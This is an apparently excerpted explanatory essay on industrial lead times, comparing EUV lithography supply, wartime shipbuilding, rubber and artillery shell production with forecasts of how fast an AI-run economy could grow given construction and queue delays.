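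Zeiss has delayed ASML twice before, according to Bits&Chips, once when chipmakers first adopted EUV and again during the pandemic. Zeiss now says it is also adding capacity at another site and can expand further if needed. It has an interest in reassuring its customers, but ASML's growth from 48 machines to about 65 in a year suggests that Zeiss is delivering the mirrors.

If demand went far beyond these plans, the delays would add up. A new Zeiss site might take four years, the mirrors a year, the machine four months, and transport and installation six months. The first wafers would need another four months, so the chips would arrive more than six years after Zeiss decided to build the site.

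### What money has bought

Large customers have persuaded suppliers to expand by making early commitments. Musk is building a chip factory called Terafab in Texas, and ASML's planned capacity increases take Terafab's needs into account, according to Euronext. A newcomer with enough money can therefore get machines if it tells ASML what it needs while ASML is still planning its capacity.

Paying for research in advance has saved less time. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together acquired 23% of ASML and promised €1.38 billion for its research. Intel hoped its share of the money would bring EUV and machines for larger wafers forward by up to two years. Chipmakers began volume production with EUV only in 2018, later than the industry had expected, and gave up on the larger wafers. The money helped ASML continue, but engineers still had to solve one problem after another.

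Building around the clock saves time. A site that works 50 hours a week could in theory more than triple its hours by never stopping. The saving is smaller in practice, because crews get in each other's way and concrete still has to harden. In Kumamoto, crews worked day and night and finished the building in about 20 months. Working this way requires two or three times as many workers, who were already scarce in Arizona.

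Copying a working setup saves the most time in the stages after construction. AgiBot needed about four months to get its first robot workstation running in a customer's factory, and one to two weeks for each copy, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. Intel has long equipped new fabs with the same machines and settings as an existing one, so that engineers don't have to develop the process again. Copying doesn't help with the first plant for a new product, because the company doesn't have a working setup to copy yet.

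A chipmaker can also put up a building before it needs one. VerWey reports that the building accounts for 20 to 40% of the cost of a new fab, so an empty one for a $20 billion fab would cost $4–8 billion. Intel's Fab 42 building had been standing for years when the company decided in 2017 to finish the plant, but production still took more than three years to begin. Intel had to install the machines, and it was struggling with the process it planned to run on them.

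## Ships and shells for governments at war

A government at war is the closest historical match to a buyer with unlimited money, and it can also use the law to put its orders first. In the Second World War, the United States cut the time to build a cargo ship from months to weeks and created a synthetic rubber industry in about four years. Since 2022 it has spent billions of dollars on artillery shells, but in March 2026 it was making little more than a third as many per month as it had planned.

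### Liberty ships

In 1941 German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than Britain could replace them. The US Maritime Commission responded with a standard freighter, the *Liberty ship*, which was 135 metres long and carried about 10,000 tons. Over four years, 16 American yards delivered 2,699 of them, by far the largest production run of any class of ship, according to Thompson (1999), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*

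The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from the laying of the keel, the backbone of the hull, to delivery. It spent 150 of those days on the slipway, where the yard assembled the hull before launching it. Workers spent the rest fitting it out on the water. Early Liberty ships took about 230 days, but by 1943 the typical time was about 40.

Much of that reduction came from moving work off the slipway. A slipway can launch 2.4 ships a year if each hull occupies it for 150 days, and 12 if each occupies it for 30. Crews built the bow, the deckhouse and large pieces of the hull at the same time in workshops and open areas behind the slipways, and cranes then lifted the sections into place. Welding made this easier because a welder works alone and can learn simple seams in weeks, whereas riveting takes a team and hundreds of thousands of aligned holes. Crews could also turn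 a section on the ground so that the welder worked downwards, which is much faster than working overhead.

The design also helped. The commission chose an old type of steam engine because many firms could make it and warships needed all the modern turbines and gears. Yards built the same ship again and again, so workers could repeat one small task instead of learning a trade.

Opening more yards increased the number of ships but didn't shorten the time needed to build each one. The yards were built quickly. The expansion time was ten months at Richmond, California, where a company led by the industrialist Henry Kaiser signed a contract for similar British freighters in December 1940, laid the first keel in April 1941 while still building the yard, and delivered the first ship that October.

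Shorter building times also reduced the number of berths the programme needed. The yards delivered an average of 1.85 ships a day. By Little's law, at that rate they would have 74 ships under construction at once if each took 40 days, but 425 if each took 230 days.

### Four and a half days on the slipway

In November 1942 a Kaiser yard in Richmond launched the *Robert E. Peary* 4 days and 15½ hours after laying its keel. Three days later the ship was complete. The fast build was partly a publicity stunt, done in competition with another Kaiser yard that had launched a ship after ten days.

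The *Peary*'s 112 hours on the slipway were counted from the laying of the keel, when much of the ship already existed in large sections nearby. A Liberty ship took roughly a million hours of labour at first and about half that later in the war. Fitting even 500,000 hours into 112 would have required almost 4,500 people working on the hull around the clock. Most of the work must have been done beforehand or elsewhere, and the engine and steel plates came from other companies with their own lead times.

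The *Peary* was like a hot lot in a chip factory. The yard prepared everything in advance and gave the ship first claim on cranes and workers. No yard made that pace routine, but the ship was sound enough to serve through the war, so the record build shows how little time final assembly needs when every part is ready.

For ordinary ships, building time fell to about a sixth of what it had been, while labour hours only halved. Much of the time saved therefore came from having more people work on each ship at once and from doing more of the work before the keel was laid.

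### Learning, cranes and cracks

The economist Peter Thompson found in the yards' records that other things had changed during the Liberty ship programme, even though the ship's design hardly had. Economists had long treated the halving of labour hours as a textbook case of learning by doing, in which workers get faster simply because they repeat a task, and the stable design had made the ship seem ideal for measuring this.

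The yards had kept adding equipment, and ship quality had fallen. In a first draft, Thompson (1997) studied Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, and measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop serious fractures. The draft attributed virtually all the increase in output per worker to more equipment, lower quality, new methods and fuller use of the yard. In the more cautious published version, Thompson (2001) found that estimates of learning change a lot once the equipment is counted, and that part of the gain came at the expense of quality. Learning was probably real but smaller than economists had believed.

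This makes the Liberty programme a somewhat better precedent for a rich buyer, who can pay for cranes on the first day but has to wait for experience. The fractures are a reason for caution about the rest of the gain. A crack in a riveted hull often stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can spread to the next. The steel of the time also turned brittle in cold water, and the square corners of the hatches concentrated the stress. A few Liberty ships broke in two. Yards and designers later rounded the corners and added riveted strips to stop cracks, but by then hundreds of ships were at sea.

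Materials limited even this programme. In July 1942 the commission cancelled a half-built yard in New Orleans that was to make 200 Liberty ships, because there wasn't enough steel plate for it.

### Synthetic rubber

In early 1942 Japan conquered the plantations that supplied about 90% of American rubber. Chemists already knew how to make a substitute. German companies had done so in the 1930s by combining butadiene, a gas, with styrene, a liquid, in soapy water. A batch took roughly 12 hours to react.

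The United States made about 230 tons of this rubber in 1941 and about 70,000 tons a month in 1945. The government paid some $700 million for the plants, and the companies agreed to share their patents. Denain and Rivière cite the programme as evidence that building an industry from almost nothing took four years, even with massive government funding and wartime urgency. Nearly all of those four years was expansion time, since the reaction itself takes half a day. Companies had to build separate plants for butadiene, styrene and the rubber, and tyre makers had to learn to work with a stiffer material.

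Using existing factories saved time. Butadiene can be made from oil or alcohol, and the oil-based plants competed with aviation fuel production for equipment. In 1943 most of the butadiene came from alcohol, because the country already had distilleries. Meanwhile the government reduced demand by rationing tyres from January 1942 and later setting a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour to make them last.

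### Artillery shells since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army was buying 155-millimetre shells at a rate of about 14,000 a month, just enough for training, according to Breaking Defense's *Army ‘hitting stride’ with 155mm production* (2025). Ukraine needed thousands a day. The Army set a series of targets.

| Date | Monthly output | Target at that time |
|---|---|---|
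| Early 2022 | 14,000 | none above training needs |
| October 2023 | about 28,000 | 80,000 by the end of 2025 |
| July 2024 | 36,000 | 100,000 by late 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by mid-2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | no complete plan for 100,000 |

The first target comes from Defense One's *Army spending $1.5B on 155mm rounds to feed Ukrainian artillery* (2023), and the July 2024 figures come from a Reuters investigation. In June 2025 the Army still expected to miss its date by only a few months, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). A month later, Minadeo (2025) reported in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* that output had not risen for almost a year. The last row comes from the Pentagon inspector general's findings, reported in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). Output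 barely changed for 20 months. It may have fallen slightly between 2025 and 2026, or the Army and the inspector general may count differently.

Money was not the obvious obstacle to making more shells, since the Army spent $4.5 billion on 155-millimetre production between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver, 2026). American stocks fell by more than 3.6 million shells during the same war, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). Replacing them would take more than eight years at 36,000 shells a month, or more than three years at 100,000, if no more were fired or given away.

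### Forging the shell bodies

To make a shell, workers heat a block of steel to about 1,000°C and press it into a hollow body. Machines then cut the body to size, squeeze the open end into a nose, harden the steel and fit a copper band that grips the grooves in the gun barrel. Another plant fills the body with explosive. A single shell probably needs only a few days of work in total.

The inspector general called the shells' metal bodies the limiting factor in reaching 100,000 a month, according to Army Times (2026). Four plants were supposed to supply the bodies.

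| Plant | Planned monthly output | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |

Scranton fell behind because it had trouble upgrading its equipment, Breaking Defense reports. The machinery was in poor condition before the war. According to Reuters, the Army bought fewer than 3,000 shells a month in the mid-2010s, and General Dynamics, which runs the Pennsylvania plants, said in a 2021 briefing that one key site had 83 machines more than 50 years old.

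The bodies in the table total 46,000, which is 10,000 more than the number of shells finished in March. Some of the extra bodies may have been on their way to the next plant, but loading or propellant may also have held up production that month, even if forging sets the limit later.

Mesquite accounts for nearly half of the missing 64,000 shells. In the fall of 2022 General Dynamics offered the Army a choice between copying Scranton's old presses, ordering the machines one by one, and buying a complete line that the Turkish company Repkon already had available. Repkon's line used a newer method, *flow-forming*, in which rollers squeeze and stretch spinning metal. The Army chose Repkon's line for speed and ordered three.

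According to ProPublica, the line was designed for an older shell made of a different steel and had never made the newer one. Repkon did not let the Army or General Dynamics inspect the lines its other customers were running. Congress had waived the usual contracting rules for Ukraine, so the Army could award the work without competition and before settling the terms. The Army did not require a demonstration of the whole process first, and says a formal test was impossible before all the machines were installed.

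The factory opened in May 2024, 18 months after the first contract, which is quick for a Western plant. But the presses misshaped the shells, the flow-forming machines cracked them, and robot arms caught fire. General Dynamics missed eight deadlines, and in August 2025 the Army stopped work on two of the three lines. The project has cost the government $533 million, and in December 2025 General Dynamics was still receiving payments for the second and third lines. General Dynamics, which disputes ProPublica's account, is replacing most of the Turkish equipment with traditional machines and investing $200 million of its own. It expects to start production in 2027.

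The Army had some reason to gamble on a finished line, because forging machines have long lead times and buying a finished line seemed to avoid the wait. But the faster delivery came with a greater risk of failing qualification, and the factory did fail it. Buying one line and testing it before ordering two more would have limited the loss. Starting a conventional line at the same time would have cost more but protected the schedule.

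Ingersoll, which is making the same shell, had a more ordinary start. It opened in the fall of 2024, went through its first acceptance tests in 2025 and had reached two-thirds of its planned output by March 2026.

### Explosives, propellant and loading

A shell holds about ten kilograms of TNT, so 100,000 shells a month would require 12,000 tons of TNT a year. The United States had made no TNT since 1986. The last TNT plant in Europe or North America, in Poland, makes about 10,000 tons a year, according to Reuters, and has other customers. The Army's backup supplier was in eastern Ukraine, and Russian troops captured it in 2022.

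In November 2024 the U.S. Army signed a contract with Repkon's former American branch for a new TNT plant in Kentucky (U.S. Army, 2024). Defence Blog's *U.S. Army commits $404M to build its first TNT plant* reports that completion has moved to February 2029. If that date holds, the plant will be finished seven years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Before the war, the Army had been switching to an explosive that was less likely to go off by accident. In 2023 it went back to TNT, which was cheaper and quickly raised output by 25%, though it also increased the need for the scarcer material. TNT melts at 80°C, so workers pour it into the shell as a liquid. By the thickness rule, a filling 12 centimetres across takes several hours to cool. If the TNT hardens unevenly, it leaves holes that could make the shell explode in the gun.

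Propellant, the charge that drives the shell out of the gun, also became a limit. The modern charges need a grade of nitrocellulose that no American plant could make, so the Army imported it from France, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Canada. It also revived an older charge that uses a different grade, and opened two plants to make it, according to Major General John Reim, who ran ammunition production. A planned replacement for the old propellant plant in Virginia was already a decade late. In *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*, Roaten reports an Army official's view that starting such production takes time even when it is funded.

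Loading, the last step, has gone better. A new plant in Kansas that can fill 12,000 shells a month opened in April 2026 (U.S. Army, *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*). One in Arkansas should reach 50,000 a month (U.S. Army, *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*). The two plants, together with improvements at the old one in Iowa, should raise loading capacity to 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. The Army broke ground on a replacement for Iowa's wartime line only in July 2026 (Chambers, 2026, *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*).

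The supply of shell bodies limits how many shells the loading plants can fill. If Scranton and Ingersoll reach their goals, the three working plants will supply 71,000 bodies a month. The Army's latest proposal would add 20,000 a month from Mesquite and 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028. That would bring the total to 100,000, more than three years late, and the inspector general doubts the Mesquite part of the proposal.

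### What a rated order does

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to accept government contracts and give them priority, while Title III pays for new capacity through loans, subsidies and promises to buy, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains.

An order with priority is called a *rated order*. Military orders carry one of two ratings. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated orders, and a DX order, reserved for the most urgent programmes, goes ahead of DO orders too. If a rated order would otherwise arrive late, the company has to reschedule other customers' work. It also has to pass the rating on to its own suppliers, who pass it on to theirs. A company that deliberately ignores a rating can be fined, and its managers can be imprisoned.

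When the rating is passed on to suppliers, the government doesn't have to negotiate with them separately, as the transformer buyer does with the bushing maker. But American law does not bind a Turkish machine builder or a Polish explosives plant, and many of the things the Army lacked came from abroad.

Priority could do little for shells in any case. A priority rating moves the government's orders ahead of other buyers' orders, which helps when a factory is making something for those buyers that the government could use instead. Washington gave priority to vaccine contracts in this way during the pandemic. But the Army owned several of the shell plants and was their main customer, so it already had nearly every place in the line, and the government wanted 100,000 shells when the whole output was 14,000.

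By 1942, US government agencies had given so many orders a high priority that steel mills could no longer use the ratings to decide what to make first. The government then allotted fixed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium to each programme, so that the total promised did not exceed the supply. The act still allows such allocations. Congress let other wartime powers lapse in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and set wages and prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

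### Growth before and after a shock

Denain and Rivière compare how fast production grew before and after sudden jumps in demand. A factor of 2 means output doubled each year. The last column follows from the factor after the jump.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
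| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| Drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0× | 1.7× | 16 months |

They conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, and base their higher estimate for humanoid robots on that range. The range excludes rubber, which started from almost nothing, and drones. The drone figure probably covers all kinds of drones, because Denain and Rivière also report that production of small attack drones grew from workshop scale to more than two million a year.

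An average can hide uneven growth. American factories made about 330 tanks in 1940, 4,050 in 1941, 25,000 in 1942 and 29,500 in 1943. Output grew by an average factor of 4.47 a year, as in the table, but the yearly factors were 12, 6 and 1.2. Most of the growth came while the new plants were filling up, and then it nearly stopped. Growth at the average rate for a fourth year would have meant 130,000 tanks in 1944, but factories made under 18,000 because the Army needed fewer.

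The choice of end date matters for shells too. From early 2022 to March 2026, American output grew by a factor of only 1.26 a year. The table's figure of 1.7 includes Europe, and the figure for the United States alone would be lower now that output has stalled.

The wartime cases are also famous because they worked. A list of programmes picked in 1941, before anyone knew the results, would include the cancelled yard in New Orleans and others like it. Denain and Rivière are unsure whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots, since demand for useful robots could exceed demand for any of these products.

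In 1940 the United States also had much unused capacity. By the usual count, which includes people on public work programmes, about one worker in seven was unemployed, and many factories had run below capacity for a decade. A plant at 60% utilization can raise output by half without a new building and still stay below the level where queues grow steeply. Makers of transformers, turbines and lithography machines have no such reserve today. In 2022 the shell industry had old buildings but few modern machines or trained workers.

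Then, in February 1942, the government stopped carmakers from making civilian cars. They had large factories, machine tools, engineers and a workforce used to mass production, and now had only military goods to make. Chrysler had already shown that carmakers could start making weapons quickly. It agreed in August 1940 to build a tank factory near Detroit and finished its first tank there the following April, before the building was complete.

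A private buyer may achieve the same at one carmaker by offering it more than it earns from cars. But that buyer can't close a whole industry, ration tyres, make rivals share their patents or allot the country's steel. Washington used few of these powers for shells and relied on money, priority and looser contracting rules, all of which a rich company could roughly match. Washington also coordinated its own purchases poorly. *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what its forces need. A private buyer with better planning might have done better with the same $4.5 billion, but it would still have needed forging lines, nitrocellulose and TNT from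 plants that did not exist.

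## What faster thinking adds, and how growth forecasts count delays

An advanced AI system with a large budget could buy an earlier place in the line or pay for more capacity, as could any buyer with the same budget. It would also think faster than an ordinary buyer, but this would shorten only the hours spent reading, calculating, comparing or writing. Most stages of a lead time mix such hours with waits for materials, machines or other people.

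| Stage | What fast thinking shortens | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Tendering | writing the specification, comparing bids | the bidders' work on their offers |
| Design | calculations and drawings | tests of anything new, the customer's approval |
| Supplier search | finding every firm that could make a part | audits and trial parts |
| Scheduling | finding a better sequence of jobs | the hours each job needs on a machine |
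| Fault diagnosis | finding the cause in the data | the wait until the fault shows |
| Approval | preparing the file, answering questions | official reviews, public consultations |

Some of the waits in the last column would shrink if the other party also used fast AI. A bidder could return an offer within the hour, and an official could check a file overnight. But faster reading would not replace the time that Shanghai's ten-day consultation on Tesla's plant gave the public to object.

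The transformer estimate shows how the two advantages interact. About 98 weeks of the 128-week lead time were waiting and 12 were design and approval.

| | Ordinary place in line | First in line, parts in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Design at today's speed | 128 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Instant design and approval | 116 weeks at best | 18 weeks |

Designing a transformer instantly would cut the lead time by at most 9% for a buyer at the back of the queue and 40% for one who has paid to skip it. The buyer at the back may save no time at all, because designers can draw the transformer while the order waits for the factory.

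Faster thinking can also shorten some queues directly. A buyer who checks every manufacturer in the world may find one with a shorter line, though this stops working once all buyers do it. Better scheduling helps everyone, because it can reduce the variability of the work, and under Kingman's approximation the wait at a machine is proportional to that variability. If a fab with a 120-day cycle and an X-factor of 4 halved its variability, the 90 days of waiting would fall to 45, and wafers would come out after 75 days with no loss of output. Predicting breakdowns and timing furnace loads well might achieve part of that reduction. The fab's owner could instead use the improvement to run the machines fuller, in which case wafers would take as long as before.

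### Eighteen months with six months of thinking

Suppose a project takes 18 months. Six of them go to thinking work such as design, purchasing, scheduling and paperwork, and the other 12 to construction, machining, testing and transport. If the thinking goes ten times faster, it takes 18 days and the project takes 12.6 months. If it goes a hundred times faster, it takes less than two days, but faster thinking alone can't bring the project below 12 months.

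The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the same argument about computers in 1967. If a share p of the time gets s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

With p at one-third, the speed-up can never exceed 1.5. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. For this project, working at 100 times human speed instead of 10 would save 16 more days. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes a related point about what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. Just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, a project that is waiting on physical processes gains little from more thought.

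In practice, the 12 months also include some thinking time. A crew finds a pipe where the drawings show a beam and stops until an engineer decides what to do. If 60 such stops lasted a day each, instant answers would save another two months. This saving is easy to overlook because a schedule records those days as construction.

### Redesign and physical trials

The calculation treats the 12 physical months as fixed, but better thinking could shorten them too. Designers can replace a thick casting with several thin ones, use steel instead of concrete, or move work into a factory and do it in parallel. The Liberty shipyards cut building time to about a sixth largely through such changes. An AI system that knew every industrial process in detail would presumably find many more.

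Finding out whether a new method works in practice, however, requires physical trials. Electron-beam welding can cut months of work on a reactor vessel to a day, but no reactor was using it eight years after Sheffield Forgemasters began developing it. The shell factory in Mesquite skipped physical trials of its new methods and then failed.

Suppose a redesign would cut the 12 months to six, but needs a nine-month trial first. A buyer who waits for the trial gets the first unit after 15 months, three months later than with the old method. Starting the first unit the old way and running the trial alongside is better. A second unit started with the new method in month nine is then ready in month 15 instead of month 21. The redesign doesn't help a buyer who wants only one unit, but an industry that builds the same thing repeatedly saves six months on each unit built after the trial.

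Developing a process usually takes more than one trial, so better thinking can save more time than faster thinking by reducing the number of trials. If a process needs ten rounds of experiments, each with 40 days in the factory and ten days of analysis, development takes 500 days. Instant analysis reduces this to 400 days. Choosing experiments well enough to need only five rounds reduces it to 250, even if the analysis is as slow as before. Doing both reduces it to 200.

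Amodei accepts that experiments often have to run in sequence and that a major project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. He also thinks these limits loosen over time, because intelligent systems can invent faster methods, such as testing on cells instead of animals. In an online discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader doubted that anyone could be sure a bottleneck was unavoidable, since AI could put far more intellectual work into each problem than people ever have. Another suggested that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold.

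That second estimate is plausible only where manual handling takes up most of the time. If 25 of the 40 days in a trial go to preparing samples and waiting for technicians, robots that make this part ten times faster would cut the trial to about 18 days. They would not shorten a 1,000-hour endurance test. Simulation can replace some trials, but engineers have to check a simulation against measurements before they rely on it for a new material or process.

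### An economy that builds its own machines

The same delays matter for forecasts of how fast a whole economy could grow with AI. In 2026 Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, published a series of calculations that covers these delays in unusual detail. The first part, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work with today's production methods.

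Binder uses US government tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Other tables show which machines and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. If the economy reinvests everything it makes and its industries have the right proportions, they can all grow at the same steady rate. The highest such rate is the *von Neumann growth rate*, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

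If plants run around the clock except for normal maintenance, the calculated growth rate is 0.79 a year. This means that every $100 worth of machines and buildings produces new ones at a rate of roughly $79 a year, after replacing what wears out. The new ones soon start producing too, so the economy doubles in about 0.9 years. The robots and computers that supply the labour slow growth only a little, since the rate would be 0.85 if labour cost nothing.

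Another version of the calculation assumes that every plant runs all 168 hours of the week, which raises the rate to 1.26. Under Kingman's approximation, queues grow without limit at machines with no spare time unless the work is perfectly regular, so no real economy could reach that rate. Binder presents the figure as a theoretical maximum.

### How a lag slows growth

The calculation so far assumes that a new factory starts producing as soon as its materials exist, but steel and machines sit in half-built factories for months before they produce anything. A short derivation gives the effect of this delay.

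Let K(t) be the capital in use at time t, and let each unit of capital make a units of new capital a year. If new capital takes L years to enter service, the capital that starts working today dates from L years ago:

growth of K at time t = a × K(t − L)

If capital grows steadily at the rate g, it was smaller L years ago by the factor exp(−gL). Dividing both sides by K(t) gives

g = a·exp(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation, so the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value and correct it repeatedly. With a = 0.79 and a lag of half a year, a guess of 0.60 on the right side gives 0.585. Putting 0.585 back in gives 0.590, and repeating this settles at 0.589.

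| Lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Construction time with even spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.79 | 0.9 years | none |
| 3 months | 0.67 | 1.0 years | 6 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 1 year |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 2 years |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years | 4 years |

The last column follows from a rule in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that the lag is about half the construction time, because the first materials in a building wait for the whole construction period and the last ones hardly at all. TSMC's first fab in Arizona, which took 43 months, fits this rule if the building made up 30% of the cost and the machines arrived evenly over a year. The average dollar then waited about 22 months for volume production.

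The full model has separate lags for buildings and for everything else. When both lags are six months, it gives 0.58, almost the same as the short formula's result.

A four-year construction time, longer than almost any in the previous chapters, would therefore roughly double the doubling time. Growth would continue, partly because a slower-growing economy loses less by waiting. The lag matters more as machines become more productive. If their productivity, a, doubled to 1.58, an economy without lags would double in half the time, but with a two-year lag the doubling time would fall only from 1.9 years to 1.3. Binder also allows production methods to change, with cheaper, short-lived equipment and no offices. The growth rate is then between 1 and 2 a year, and construction time becomes one of the main limits.

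### The durations Binder uses

For the later calculations, Binder collected durations for individual industries. A power transformer takes three months, which matches the time such units spend in the factory, and a ship takes 12 months. An advanced AI system would remove all regulatory time, and robot crews working day and night would build as fast as anyone has managed. Bringing a finished plant into operation would take about a third as long as it does now. Transport would be 1.3 to 3 times faster, depending on the vehicle.

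The production times change as follows.

| Product | Today | With advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel | 3 days | 1 day |
| Aluminium, cement | 1 week | 2–3 days |
| Advanced wafers | 90 days | 30 days |
| Timber, from harvest to mill | 90 days | 72 days |
| Precast concrete, hardening | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Medicines from cultured cells | 30–60 days | 30–60 days |

The last two lines are examples of the floors Binder keeps. Others include the time needed to harden furnace linings, prepare catalysts and raise a chip factory's yield.

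The 30 days for a wafer look optimistic. That is close to the raw process time on present machines, which leaves almost no time for waiting, and even Rapidus is aiming for 50 days for ordinary wafers. A fab could reach 30 days with single-wafer machines and plenty of spare capacity, but it would then need more equipment for the same output, which the model doesn't add. The two weeks for concrete are pessimistic, since steam-cured parts can often carry load well before then.

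Such averages also hide slow items. Three days is reasonable for ordinary steel, but a large forged ring takes months. The world needs so few of these rings that they hardly affect the average, but those months matter a great deal to anyone building a reactor.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* says that Binder wrote the appendices with heavy help from Anthropic's AI model Claude and that they are less polished than the main text. The appendices contain the formulas and most of the durations. The lag formula is easy to check by hand, and the transformer time agrees with evidence from manufacturers. Other inputs are harder to verify. For example, Binder relied on Claude's engineering judgement, without measurements, to estimate how far designers could slim down each kind of equipment.

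### Leaving out the queues

Binder excludes the years that buyers wait for transformers, turbines and aircraft, arguing that these waits reflect the length of the queue rather than the time needed to build the product. A transformer with a lead time of 128 weeks therefore counts as three months in the calculation.

This is right for an economy that is already growing steadily. An order waiting in a queue ties up no steel, copper or winding machines beyond what the deposit pays for. If everyone knows the wait is two years, a planner who needs a transformer in 2030 can order it in 2028 and lose nothing. The same is true of permits if the builder applies early and spends little before the decision. Waiting inside a factory does tie up resources, because a half-finished wafer has already used machine time and materials. Binder's figure of 90 days for a wafer includes that waiting.

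The argument fails when demand jumps. Buyers can't order two years early for a boom that began last month, so the queue then reflects a shortage of factory capacity. GE Vernova has 116 GW under contract and ships about 20 GW a year, so at that rate delivery would take nearly six years, even if a model ignored the queue. A model of the early years can leave out queues only if it limits each industry's output to what its existing plants can make.

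Binder's separate model of the transition does this, starting from today's economy, which is badly suited to building itself. Machinery makes up 1.1% of output and would need to reach about 17%, and the share of primary metals would have to grow elevenfold. In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and where new capacity goes, while consumption stays at its current level.

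In the model in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), machinery and metal production double within months because they start small and the rest of the economy can support them. Energy is the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Without lags, energy output doubles after 2.4 years. Realistic lags of a few months for buildings and a few weeks for equipment raise this to about four years, and the second doubling takes about two more. The lags slow the transition more than they slow steady growth because new machine factories have to be finished before they can equip the next ones.

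In a simpler version of the calculation, total output doubles after about five years if investors put 13% of national income into the robot economy every year, and after about twelve years if they put in 0.1%. Investing 130 times as much brings the doubling forward by only about seven years because most of the growth comes from machines that the robot economy builds for itself.

Electricity offers a rough test of whether a doubling in four years is possible. The United States uses about 500 GW on average. Doubling that with gas turbines running 90% of the time would take some 560 GW of new capacity. The three big turbine makers together build a little over 50 GW a year, so they would need 11 years at today's output, even if they sold only to the United States. About 2,500 GW of solar panels would produce the same energy. The world installs roughly 600 GW a year, so four years of world output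 would be enough, leaving aside batteries and power lines. A doubling in four years is therefore conceivable, but not with turbines unless their makers expand output several times over.

The transition model also leaves out some kinds of delay. It divides the economy into 71 industries, and totals that broad hide shortages of specific parts such as transformer bushings or single-crystal blades. Its planner, unlike the turbine makers, never hesitates to expand. Binder does expect investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers in the first years, and prices of physical goods to rise. Other simplifications make the modeled transition too slow. By the time AI can do all this work, companies will probably have built many more robots and machine tools than exist today, and better technology would speed things up further. With present methods, though, four years looks closer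 to the best case than to the likely one.

### Would chips be the limit?

Some critics expect advanced chips to hold back such an economy more than energy does. Chip factories are slow to build, and the largest orders have the longest lead times. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an AI developer can rent less than $30 million worth of computing with almost no wait, but has to negotiate and wait for delivery to buy tens of thousands of processors. Even larger orders require building data centres and expanding chip production, which takes years.

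Binder replies that chips are too small a part of the total to matter much. Data centres account for only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy. He also says that planners can make up for long lead times by building more capacity in advance, and that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. The table in *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows a larger effect: with robots ten times as expensive and ten times as much computing per worker, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and the doubling time rises from under 11 months to 18. Binder has also said that he hasn't studied chips in detail and that a shortage could be hidden inside a broader industry.

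The number of processors needed depends on how much computing each robot requires. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes one petaflop per second (a million billion calculations). At that level, 100 million robots working around the clock would need about 27 million current processors. At 60 processors to a wafer, that is some 450,000 wafers, which the industry could easily supply, since one fab making 25,000 a month could produce them in a year and a half, ignoring defects and memory chips.

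But the estimate of one petaflop comes from work by Joseph Carlsmith, whose plausible range spans four powers of ten. If each robot needed 100 times as much, the order would grow to about 45 million wafers, a year's output for 150 such fabs. Those fabs would need around 900 EUV machines, which is more than eight years of production at the rate ASML plans for 2028. Expanding ASML's output further could take more than six years, counting from the decision to build a new Zeiss site to the first chips. Chips would then clearly limit the first few doublings. More efficient AI models would shrink the order, and faster thinking can improve the models without waiting for any factory.

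*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes chip production as one of three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In this loop, robots build chip factories, the chips run more AI, and the AI designs better robots. Every loop has a time lag, which is one reason Forethought considers an extremely sudden jump unlikely. Chip factories have some of the longest lags in industry, so this loop would probably be slower than improvements in software.

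### What other forecasts assume about delays

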